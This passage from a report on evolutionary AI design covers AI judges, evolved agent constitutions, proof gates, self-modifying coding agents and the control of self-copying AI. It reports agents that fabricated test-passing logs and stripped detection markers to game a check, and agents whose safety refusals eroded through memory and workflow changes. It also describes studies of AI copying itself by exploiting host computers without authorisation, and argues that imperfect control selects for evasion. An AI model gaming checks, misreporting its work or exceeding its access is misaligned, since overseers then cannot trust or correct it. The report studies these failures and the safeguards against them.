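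People can also only select for traits they notice. A reviewer might prefer the tutor that sounds most confident, and repeated selection would then favour confidence whether or not the answers were true.

### Learned preferences and AI judges

A preference model stretches human judgment further. People compare a few hundred pairs of candidates, and a model learns to give each candidate a rating r that predicts their choices. In a common version,

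chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A's rating is 1 higher than B's, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. If it is 2 higher, the model predicts 88%. The ratings can then be the fitness function for thousands of candidates that nobody has looked at.

A language model can also act as a judge without this training, by scoring candidates against a written description. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) presents this as a way to automate interactive evolution, so that a search can aim for any quality people can describe. *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (2026) applies the idea to simulated creatures, using a model that interprets images to select those that best fit a description in words. For some of the more abstract descriptions, the researchers also had people select the creatures, and compared the results.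 Designers who plan to rely on an AI judge should make the same comparison on their own task, because agreement on a few sample candidates doesn't show that a long search would produce similar results.

Feedback can also guide a search that keeps a diverse archive of designs, such as MAP-Elites. An AI judge can place each tutoring program in a cell, for example by how strict or playful it is, and score it against others in that cell. Or people can say which of two candidates is more like a third, and a model can learn from their answers which differences matter to them. The search then produces a range of good designs instead of only the one the judge scores highest. This protects against a judge that overrates one style, but not against one that makes the same mistake in every cell.

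The main danger is that the search finds candidates that the judge rates highly but people would not. A preference model can fail when candidates no longer resemble the ones people compared, as the predictor did in the protein search. Judges that read text can also be manipulated, like the guards who obeyed a "critical system override".

Even a fairly accurate judge can approve mostly bad candidates when good ones are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates have the quality the designers want, and the judge approves 90% of these and 2% of the others. It then approves 9 good candidates and about 20 bad ones. People should therefore compare the leading candidates from time to time and use the results to update the judge.

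### Evolving the rules that agents follow

In the methods so far, values enter the search through the scoring, but they can also be part of what evolves, for example as rules in a constitution. Here, a constitution is a list of written rules that a language-model agent receives with every decision. One language model rewrites the rules, the evaluator runs a group of agents that follow them, and the constitutions that lead to the best results become parents. The models' weights stay the same. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related system, EvolutionaryAgent, in which social norms evolve in a controlled direction without intervention at every step.

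Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested the method on six agents in a small grid world. The agents had 40 turns to gather materials for two building projects, and could also attack or steal from each other. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminated the agent that had contributed least. The fitness function was

0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival rate − 0.2 × conflict

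Negative totals counted as zero. Since the simulation always removed four of the six agents, the highest possible score was 0.6. The search ran for 30 iterations on three islands and tried each constitution twice.

| Constitution | Score | Productivity | Actions spent communicating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage opponents and hoard resources | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
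| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The evolved rules are much more specific than the human-written ones. The first is that agents should immediately deposit any material their team needs, whereas agents told to be helpful spent most of their turns sending messages. But the comparison gives evolution an advantage, because the search could revise its rules after seeing results and the people who wrote the other constitutions could not.

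The experiment also shows how easily evolution can leave out a value. The evolved constitution has no rule about honesty, which the score doesn't measure. It also allows agents to retaliate, while the human-written one forbids all harm. The agents lived in peace under the evolved rules, but the score did not guarantee this. If a third of the agents survived in each case, a society with 90% productivity and 30% conflict would score 0.49, higher than the 0.45 for a peaceful society with 70% productivity. The evolved rules beat the human-written ones under all 27 combinations of weights that Kumar and colleagues tried. That makes the ranking more credible, but a new search with other weights might still find less peaceful rules.

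Each simulation involves about 180 decisions by agents. If each decision takes one model call, running two simulations per constitution takes about 360 calls, which is a lot of compute for scoring a page of text.

#### When the incentives change

An evolved constitution can also become harmful when conditions change. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) compared evolved rules with rules that agents proposed and voted on themselves. In one of its three environments, a public goods game, each agent receives ten tokens a round and can put any number of them into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by a fixed number and divides it equally. The evolved rules, found by a search with a multiplier of 1.5, required agents to contribute everything and punish those who didn't.

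| Multiplier | No constitution | Rules the agents voted on | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

With a multiplier of 0.75, every token in the pool loses a quarter of its value, but the evolved rules still made agents contribute. Their score hardly changed while the alternatives improved, so the evolved rules went from best to worst. They also did best in a grid world, but neither method helped in a trading game.

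In 30 runs, agents that wrote their own rules never proposed punishment, which the search had found useful. Niranjani and colleagues suggest, but did not test, starting with evolved rules and letting the agents amend them. That could make the rules more adaptable, but it would give the agents more control over the values they follow.

#### Selecting for something else by accident

Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, wanted to evolve hostile agents that could test a cooperative constitution. At first they scored each side by its own success. In the grid world, the "hostile" side became productive instead, and the two sides' scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.088). The two sides really competed only when the researchers scored the difference between them.

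Kumar and colleagues also tried scoring the hostile side only by how badly its opponents did. With two simulations per constitution, fitness peaked at 0.871 in generation 5 and fell to 0.508 by generation 30. The language model that rewrote the rules kept adding productive ones, although the score did not reward them. With five simulations per constitution, final fitness was 0.825. They conclude that noisy scores let the model's own tendencies dominate. Here the rules drifted towards harmless behaviour, but the same process could erode a value the designers wanted to keep. These are single runs, so their recommended minimum of five simulations is only a rough guide.

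#### Values that cost their holder

Values are harder to preserve if agents that hold them multiply more slowly. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies AI farmers that grow hops or barley and trade with each other to make beer. Each farmer gives some of its beer to humans and uses the rest to expand. A farmer that gives away half its beer expands half as fast as one that keeps it all. If every farm changed hands each round and everyone traded, selfish farmers could grow from 1% of the population to a majority in seven rounds.

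In simulations with language models, farmers that simply shared soon disappeared. Sharing lasted longer when farmers also refused to trade with selfish partners, but it eventually collapsed too. Under the most durable rule, farmers shared, and excluded selfish partners, only while enough others did the same. The rule survives hard times by suspending the payments to humans, so designers would have to decide whether that is acceptable. The rule also works only if farmers can read each other's constitutions before they trade.

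### Designs that people can read

A person can read an evolved constitution or program, but not the weights of an evolved network. Reading requires no evaluations and can reveal problems that no score would show, such as the missing rule about honesty. Instead of reading every candidate, designers can read each one that sets a new best score before it becomes a parent. If scores arrived in random order, a search of 2,500 candidates would produce only about eight of these, though a search that keeps improving will produce more.

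A design written in a readable language can still be hard to read, because evolved programs tend to bloat. Designers may need to make length an objective or a constraint. Written rules also leave room for interpretation, though specific rules appear to make agents' behavior easier to predict. In the grid-world experiment, agents told to be helpful, harmless and honest scored from 0.15 to 0.35 across ten runs, while the more specific evolved rules scored between 0.55 and 0.57.

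Better tools could reduce the work. *EvoMaestro* (2026) presents a tool for inspecting and steering LLM-driven evolution. Twelve participants, ten of them graduate students, used both it and ShinkaEvolve's web interface. They had 15 minutes per task to find promising programs, describe their strategies and spot weaknesses in the evaluator. Spotting these weaknesses is probably the best use of a reviewer's time, because fixing an evaluator improves the selection of every later candidate.

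### Proof as a gate

Tests and reviewers check only some of a program's possible behavior, while a mathematical proof can cover every permitted input. In a search with a proof gate, a candidate enters the population only if it comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step, so nobody has to trust the program or the model that wrote it.

Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, used this method at Google DeepMind in November 2026. Ordinary computers can't simulate large quantum programs, so testing them thoroughly is impossible. The researchers wrote Lean specifications that defined what each program had to do and how to count its cost. They left blanks for the program, its cost and the proofs, and teams of Gemini 4 agents filled them in. A separate verifier then checked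 each submission in a clean environment, and accepted it only if

1. the theorems and definitions still matched the original specification;
2. the proofs had no gaps and relied only on Lean's standard axioms;
3. the proved cost matched the claimed cost.

The teams were free to search however they liked, so this was not a standard evolutionary algorithm. But they could start from the best verified program so far, and the same gate would work in an evolutionary search.

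For most of the problems, cost meant the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, which are operations that take a lot of resources on error-corrected quantum computers. The program for calculating an arcsine uses 100 qubits and 3,698 T gates, for a cost of about 370,000.

| Problem | Best earlier cost | Proved cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine | Over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | Over 290 times |
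| Energy loss of particles in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Light-driven chemical reaction | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

Proofs take extra work to find, so it makes sense to use quick tests first where they exist. For the arcsine, the agents began with a restricted type of circuit that an ordinary computer can check in seconds, and reduced the cost to 415,000. They then removed the restriction and relied on proofs, which lowered it by another 11%.

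The verification gate stopped agents from weakening theorems or submitting broken proofs, but it could not correct a faulty specification. A proof shows that a circuit meets its specification, not that the specification captures what the designers value. Some agents exploited the way a specification counted one type of circuit gate, which lowered the recorded cost without improving the circuit, and the researchers had to revise the specification.

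*Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Three CNOT gates are enough to swap two qubits. An AI agent might prove that a circuit performs the swap, then claim to prove its gate count by showing that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1. Both proofs are valid, but the second has nothing to do with the circuit. The paper's framework prevents this by requiring all the guarantees to refer to the same execution of the same program.

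People still have to read the specification, but it is much shorter than the proof. For a quantum attack on RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard, Zhang and colleagues calculate that people need to review 0.43% of about 193,000 lines, or roughly 830. A reviewer who also needs to check the framework itself has to read roughly 4,400 lines.

A proof could establish that the tutoring program never opens the file of leaked questions. To prove that the program is honest, somebody would first have to define honesty in mathematical terms, and if the definition were flawed, a program could satisfy it without being honest.

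### Safety tests as selection pressure

Any test that decides which candidates survive also selects for passing the test. Suppose ten safe candidates pass a safety test for every unsafe one that does. If the unsafe ones do slightly better at the main task and leave 5% more descendants each round, they will be in the majority after 48 rounds. If their descendants all still pass the test, the pass rate won't reveal this shift.

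This can happen without deceptive alignment, in which a candidate behaves well in order to pass. Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to pass a test even though they had no concept of a test.

#### A model of deceptive beliefs

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, April 2026) examines this objection with a mathematical model. Each simulated AI model holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has a true value, which measures how good or bad its effects are in the world, and an alignment signal, which measures how good it looks in a test. A belief is deceptive if its true value is negative but its signal is positive.

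An AI model's test score is the average signal of the beliefs that the questions bring out, weighted by how strongly they do so. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

e^(β × test score)

where β is the strength of selection. With β = 15, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another is 4.5 times as likely to be chosen. True value has no direct effect on selection.

The correlation ρ between true value and signal describes how good the test is. In the simplest version, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

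1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This makes 25% of beliefs deceptive with a useless test (ρ = 0), 10% with a good one (ρ = 0.8) and none with a perfect one. With the useless test, selection raised the share to about 35%, because it removed beliefs that looked bad and kept those that looked good, including deceptive ones. Stronger selection had little effect on the final outcome, so it didn't make up for a poor test.

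Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Selection may not explain all of this increase, since some beliefs in the neutral cluster probably also count as deceptive.

Next, offspring could mutate by swapping some of their beliefs for new ones. With β = 15, mutation raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but average true value did not improve. It was slightly negative, and fell from −0.058 to −0.083 as β rose from 1 to 15.

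The last set of simulations changed the tests over time. The table shows the difference from an unchanged baseline.

| Change | Test score | True value | Share of deceptive beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions that target common deceptive beliefs | No clear change | −0.060 | – |
| Gradually better detection (rising ρ) | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) | −0.044 |
| Both, with mutation | No clear change | +0.122 | −0.087 |

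Only the combination improved true value and reduced deception without lowering test scores. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three are necessary. The benefit of better detection is also partly built into the model, because raising ρ assumes that the test has become a better guide to true value. Beliefs in the model are just pairs of numbers that contribute independently to a score. The simulations show that the objection is coherent and that rising test scores can hide a lack of progress, but we can't infer from them how quickly this would happen in a real search.

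#### Keeping some tests out of the search

Designers can use some safety tests to choose parents and keep the rest hidden until there are finalists to check, as in the audits for exploits. This is better than removing all safety tests from selection, because the search would then select only for performance.

Reusing the hidden tests weakens them quickly. Suppose every finalist is unsafe and each has a 10% chance of passing. If the designers reject each one that fails and try another, the chance that one gets through is above 50% after seven attempts. The designers should decide in advance how many finalists to try, and investigate why a finalist failed instead of just moving on to the next.

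Eicher suggests external review by people with no direct stake in a model's survival, such as a government standards body. Outside reviewers could keep the questions secret and would have less reason to allow another attempt. Replacing the questions regularly is another option, but in the simulations it lowered true value when the evaluators did not also get better at detecting deception.

### Matching methods to failures

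| Method | Failure it addresses | Main cost | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints | High performance makes up for a lost value | Precise measurement of the value | Lucky passes, and winners barely above the threshold |
| Multi-objective selection | Weights settle a trade-off before anyone has seen the options | A larger population and a human choice at the end | With many objectives, almost everything survives |
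| Interactive evolution | Nobody can write the value as a formula | Seconds or minutes of attention per candidate | Fatigue, and faults that people don't notice |
| Preference models and AI judges | There are too many candidates for people to judge | Human comparisons, or a model call per candidate | Designs that please only the judge |
| Diversity archives with feedback | The search converges on the judge's favourite style | More candidates to fill the archive | A judge that makes the same mistake in every cell |
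| Evolved constitutions | General principles are too vague to guide agents | Hundreds of model calls per candidate | Values missing from the score, or changed incentives |
| Readable designs | A good score hides how a design works | Expert time | Programs that are too long, or rules that are open to interpretation |
| Proof gates | Tests miss some inputs | Writing specifications and finding proofs | A specification that leaves out what matters |
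| Hidden safety tests | Selection favours designs that merely pass | Tests that the search can't use | Repeated use |

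## Limiting systems that rewrite or copy themselves

In most LLM-driven searches, the language model and the software around it stay the same while the candidates change. A circle-packing program, however good, doesn't help to write the next one. But if the candidate is a coding agent (a language model plus the code that lets it run commands and edit files), it can edit its own code, and one improvement may make later ones easier to find. Faults can carry over too, since an agent whose records of its work are misleading passes them on to whatever makes the next change.

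### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace them with tests. Their system works as follows:

1. Start an archive with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files.
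2. Choose a parent from the archive.
3. Give the parent's record of a failed task to a separate language model, which proposes one general improvement.
4. Have the parent make that improvement to its own code, which produces a new agent.
5. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
6. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

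The weights of the language models never change. The agents also can't alter the program that runs these steps.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so it is more likely to be chosen despite its lower score.

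The researchers ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (real problems in Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). They also tried simpler versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: always change the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
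| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always change the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The third row shows that the system could make almost two-thirds of the SWE-bench gain without letting improved agents make the changes. Self-modification may account for the rest, but the runs didn't cost the same. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, more than twice the roughly $10,000 cost of a run without the archive or without self-modification. Zhang and colleagues report that progress without self-modification slowed early, so a longer run might not have closed the gap, but they didn't test this.

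On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% of tasks, up from 14.2%, a smaller gain than on the 50 tasks that guided the search. The improvements also transferred unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent, but the best Polyglot agent beat its starting agent by only 1.2 percentage points.

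### Successors in 2026

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor, evaluates a potential parent by the combined results of that agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks, but A and its descendants together solved 12 of 40. Agent B solved 5 of 10, and B and its descendants together solved 24 of 40. The system would usually choose B, because B's changes seem to lead to better agents.

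*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent more evidence about what to fix by letting it compare its attempts at two tasks, or its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another branch of the family tree. In the paper's simplified model, a task fails if any of the parts it needs is faulty. If a failed task needs five parts and one is faulty, a random guess at the faulty part is right 20% of the time. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two of those parts, the chance rises to 50%. The method raised a small Qwen model's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%, and the evolved agent code reached 96.9% with a DeepSeek model.

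In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the procedure that proposes improvements part of the program that evolves. The original machine relies on coding skill to improve itself, but an agent that gets better at reviewing papers doesn't necessarily get better at editing its own code. The new system matched the original's gains on Polyglot and also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Its evolved improvement procedure, which had gained a lasting memory and a way to track performance, then helped produce better agents for grading mathematics.

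In the main experiments, the researchers kept the evaluators and the rule for choosing parents fixed. They also tried letting the system improve that rule, but the results are preliminary. They state that their experiments don't yet show self-accelerating improvement.

### The defeated check

Agents in the original Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool they had never run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that made up a log showing that its code had passed its tests. The log stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later treated the tests as passed.

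Zhang and colleagues then used the system to search for agents that didn't do this. Their detector relied on markers that the agent's code added to the log whenever a tool really ran. Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly solving the problem. Another got a perfect score after only two changes in its line of descent by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone.

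Judged by its score alone, this agent would have won. But the archive links every agent to its parent and stores the difference between their code, so the researchers could see which change had produced the perfect score. Sakana AI says this record let them catch the problem quickly. Someone still had to read it, because nothing in the loop itself would have rejected the agent.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents. They report that exploits were more frequent when the agents could see the code, but give no figures. The detector was outside the agents' control, but they could edit the code that produced its input, and hiding the detector's code doesn't prevent that. A safer design would record tool use outside the agent.

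### Misevolution

Changes to an agent can also weaken its safety without defeating any check. Shao, Ren and colleagues call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). They tested agents that change by retraining their own model, collecting memories, making or adopting tools, or reorganising their workflow.

In the memory test, a coding agent worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and summarised the strategies that had worked. The researchers then gave it those summaries along with requests for harmful code. In the workflow test, 20 rounds of search improved how an agent solved ordinary coding tasks. The last column shows the effect of simple warnings in the prompt, such as telling the agent to treat memories as references, not rules.

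| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The evolved workflow made three attempts at each task and combined them in a step that tended to favor the most detailed answer. For a harmful request, this seemingly safe workflow could therefore produce working malicious code instead of a harmless imitation.

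Every model retrained on data it had generated itself became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues tested two models every 10 steps over 200 steps and found that safety declined gradually. Further safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Memory could cause a more sudden change. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent's behaviour stayed stable until about round 60. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

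To test how agents handle tools they make themselves, the researchers gave eight leading models 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task could lead the agent to make a tool, and the second let it reuse that tool where security mattered. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In another test, agents had to decide whether to adopt internet software with malicious code hidden in it. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time, but a prompt to check for safety raised this to 69.0%.

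The tool tests don't compare agents before and after evolution, so they measure unsafe behaviour but not whether evolution made it worse. The memory and workflow results are better evidence of a decline in safety, but each comes from one model and one method, and newer models may behave differently. Most of these agents learned from experience instead of competing for survival. The workflow search is closest to the evolutionary searches in this report, and it shows how a search that scores only coding performance can remove cautious behaviour.

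### When AI systems could evolve on their own

In a paper published in *PNAS* in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a broader argument about "evolvable AI", their term for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. This requires copying, inheritance, variation, and selection that makes some variants leave more copies than others, but it doesn't require human-level intelligence. They give the example of the rabies virus, which is very simple but manipulates the behaviour of mammals (*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research).

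In a "breeder" scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, variants copy themselves and compete for resources, and those that copy themselves best become common. Parasites evolved in one such ecosystem, Tierra, an early experiment with self-copying programs in a closed digital world.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, but a fixed program decides which agents reproduce, so it is still a breeder scenario. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think it moves closer to an ecosystem because its exploration is open-ended and its agents improve their own coding ability. The HUN-REN Centre adds that AI could evolve faster than living things because it can pass on what it learns and make deliberate improvements instead of relying on chance mutations.

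#### Why imperfect control selects for escape

The three researchers argue that any incomplete attempt to stop AI systems from copying themselves would stop most of them but leave the resistant ones to multiply, as antibiotics do with bacteria.

Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading, and one has a heritable trait that hides it from a control. In each round, the control deletes 90% of the copies without the trait, and then every survivor doubles.

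| Round | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 8 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 |
| 9 | Fewer than 1 on average | 512 |

After nine rounds, almost every remaining copy can evade the control. If the control deleted only half of the ordinary copies each round, the evading copies would need about 20 rounds to match them in number. Stricter control therefore selects for evasion faster, as long as some copies can evade it.

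But this doesn't make strict control counterproductive. After six rounds, the stricter control leaves 128 copies in total, while the weaker one leaves about a million, each of which could produce new variants. If no copy had been able to hide at the start, the stricter control might have wiped out the population before that ability appeared.

Ofria's self-copying programs, which evolved to stop copying when they encountered the test conditions, are a small experimental example of this kind of escape. They ran in a closed simulation, so we can't infer from them how likely a modern AI system is to do the same on the open internet.

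The paper's main recommendation is therefore that humans keep complete, central control over the reproduction of AI systems.

### Breeding or domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argued in 2025 that selection need not make AI selfish. Their paper's abstract, which appears in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, compares AI development to domestication. People choose which systems to keep and can favour obedience and non-aggression, as dog breeders did. The more intelligent planners direct the process, the less it resembles natural selection. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that "go feral", reproducing without supervision, could be very dangerous.

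Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that livestock breeding mostly changed traits such as milk or coat colour, which don't affect a farmer's control of the animal. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape. The three also point out that anyone can copy and modify a model with openly available weights. Even if its developer selected for obedience, later users might select for attention-grabbing output or the ability to get past filters.

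In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that selection by many people with different aims is still breeding. Crops and dogs also came from countless separate decisions. Varied aims also make it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same selfish drives. Chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. Boudry also notes that people set the benchmarks in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

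The chess comparison is weak evidence about coding agents. A chess program can only choose moves, so extra skill gives it no new way to affect the world, while a better coding agent may be able to change the software meant to control it. Boudry is right that humans set the benchmarks, but the agent that removed the markers still got the top score. Directed selection can produce unwanted behaviour without the competition for survival that the two sides are arguing about.

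In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. This is a real limit on testing, because a system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 random tests, but would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always worked this way, since they knew nothing about genes. That is true, but an AI system with an undetected fault can be copied a million times overnight, far faster than a dog can pass on a fault through breeding.

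The reply also cites two studies in which AI systems copied themselves. In one, the systems exploited weaknesses in the host computers without authorisation. Müller and colleagues don't attribute the copying to evolution, but say it could allow a shift from breeding to an ecosystem.

The two sides disagree less about policy than about how close and how severe the danger is. Boudry thinks that self-replicating AI will probably get loose at some point, by accident or malice, and supports a ban on releasing it. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI helping the defenders. Müller and colleagues think that the possible collapse of society justifies regulation before anyone knows how likely it is. Comparisons with computer viruses and antibiotic resistance can't settle the disagreement, because neither computer viruses nor bacteria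 can make plans, even though the hackers who write the viruses can.

### Which safeguards have been tested

| Safeguard | What it is for | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Keeping a faulty agent away from other systems | The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers used it and found no harmful behaviour, but didn't report trying to break it |
| Fixed evaluators | Stopping agents from changing their own tests | Hiding the checks reduced exploits, but one agent still defeated them |
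| Human approval | Rejecting harmful changes before they take effect | Mostly recommendations, without measurements of how much it helps |
| Ancestry records | Showing which change caused a problem | Helped to expose the defeated check |
| Rollback | Returning to an earlier version | A recovery mechanism worked during self-directed changes; another system ran on a real robot |
| Limits on copying | Keeping people in charge of how many agents run | Proposals only |

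The Darwin Gödel Machine ran every agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, with time limits and restricted web access. The self-copying studies suggest that a sandbox for more capable agents needs to withstand deliberate attacks. Developers should therefore test it with an agent trying to escape, since an agent fixing bugs may never look for a weakness.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends keeping each proposed change separate from the working system until it passes its tests. If the change affects an evaluator or the update procedure, approval should come from an authority that the change can't alter or replace. These safeguards matter more as systems like *Hyperagents* make more of their own parts editable.

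People monitored the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it had no approval step between rounds. Adding one could be practical. Reading 80 changes at 15 minutes each would take 20 hours, a small addition to a two-week run that costs $22,000. An approval step would be harder to add to Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools during a task, because each approval would interrupt the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that new skills should pass tests in a sandbox before a person approves them for general use.

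One approval may not be enough. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that safety needs checking both when an agent changes and when it reuses the change. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent made a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data. It later used the tool on medical records, where the remaining ages and postcodes could identify patients. A reviewer who saw only the first use might reasonably have approved the tool.

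Ancestry records are most useful alongside regular tests. In the customer-service simulation, tests every 10 rounds narrowed the change in behaviour to a short period, and the logs then helped trace it to the refund. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes keeping such records for prompts, memories, tools and model changes, as well as code.

Rollback has had some practical use. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that develops its own code, with each change stored in a version history. When almost all of its unsaved working files disappeared, an existing rescue mechanism activated before an operator reset the system. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes RegenHarness, which tests changes to a robot's control software before release and can reverse them. Its developers ran it on a real four-legged robot. These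 cases show that the mechanisms can operate, but not how often they would fail.

Restoring old code also can't undo what an agent has already done elsewhere, as *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) states. If an agent has sent customers' data to a stranger, going back to yesterday's version won't retrieve it, so actions of this kind need approval beforehand.

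Limits on copying have to cover permissions as well as the number of agents. If an agent may spend $100 and makes nine copies with the same allowance, the group can spend $1,000. A shared allowance would keep the total at $100 however many copies it made. Rana and Singh also propose that agents should not be able to rent computers or deploy themselves without supervision, and that every version should carry a digital signature that its developer can revoke.

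These measures work only on computers whose operators enforce them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and ignore a revoked signature. Complete central control would therefore have to begin before release, and would probably rule out publishing the weights of any model that can copy itself.
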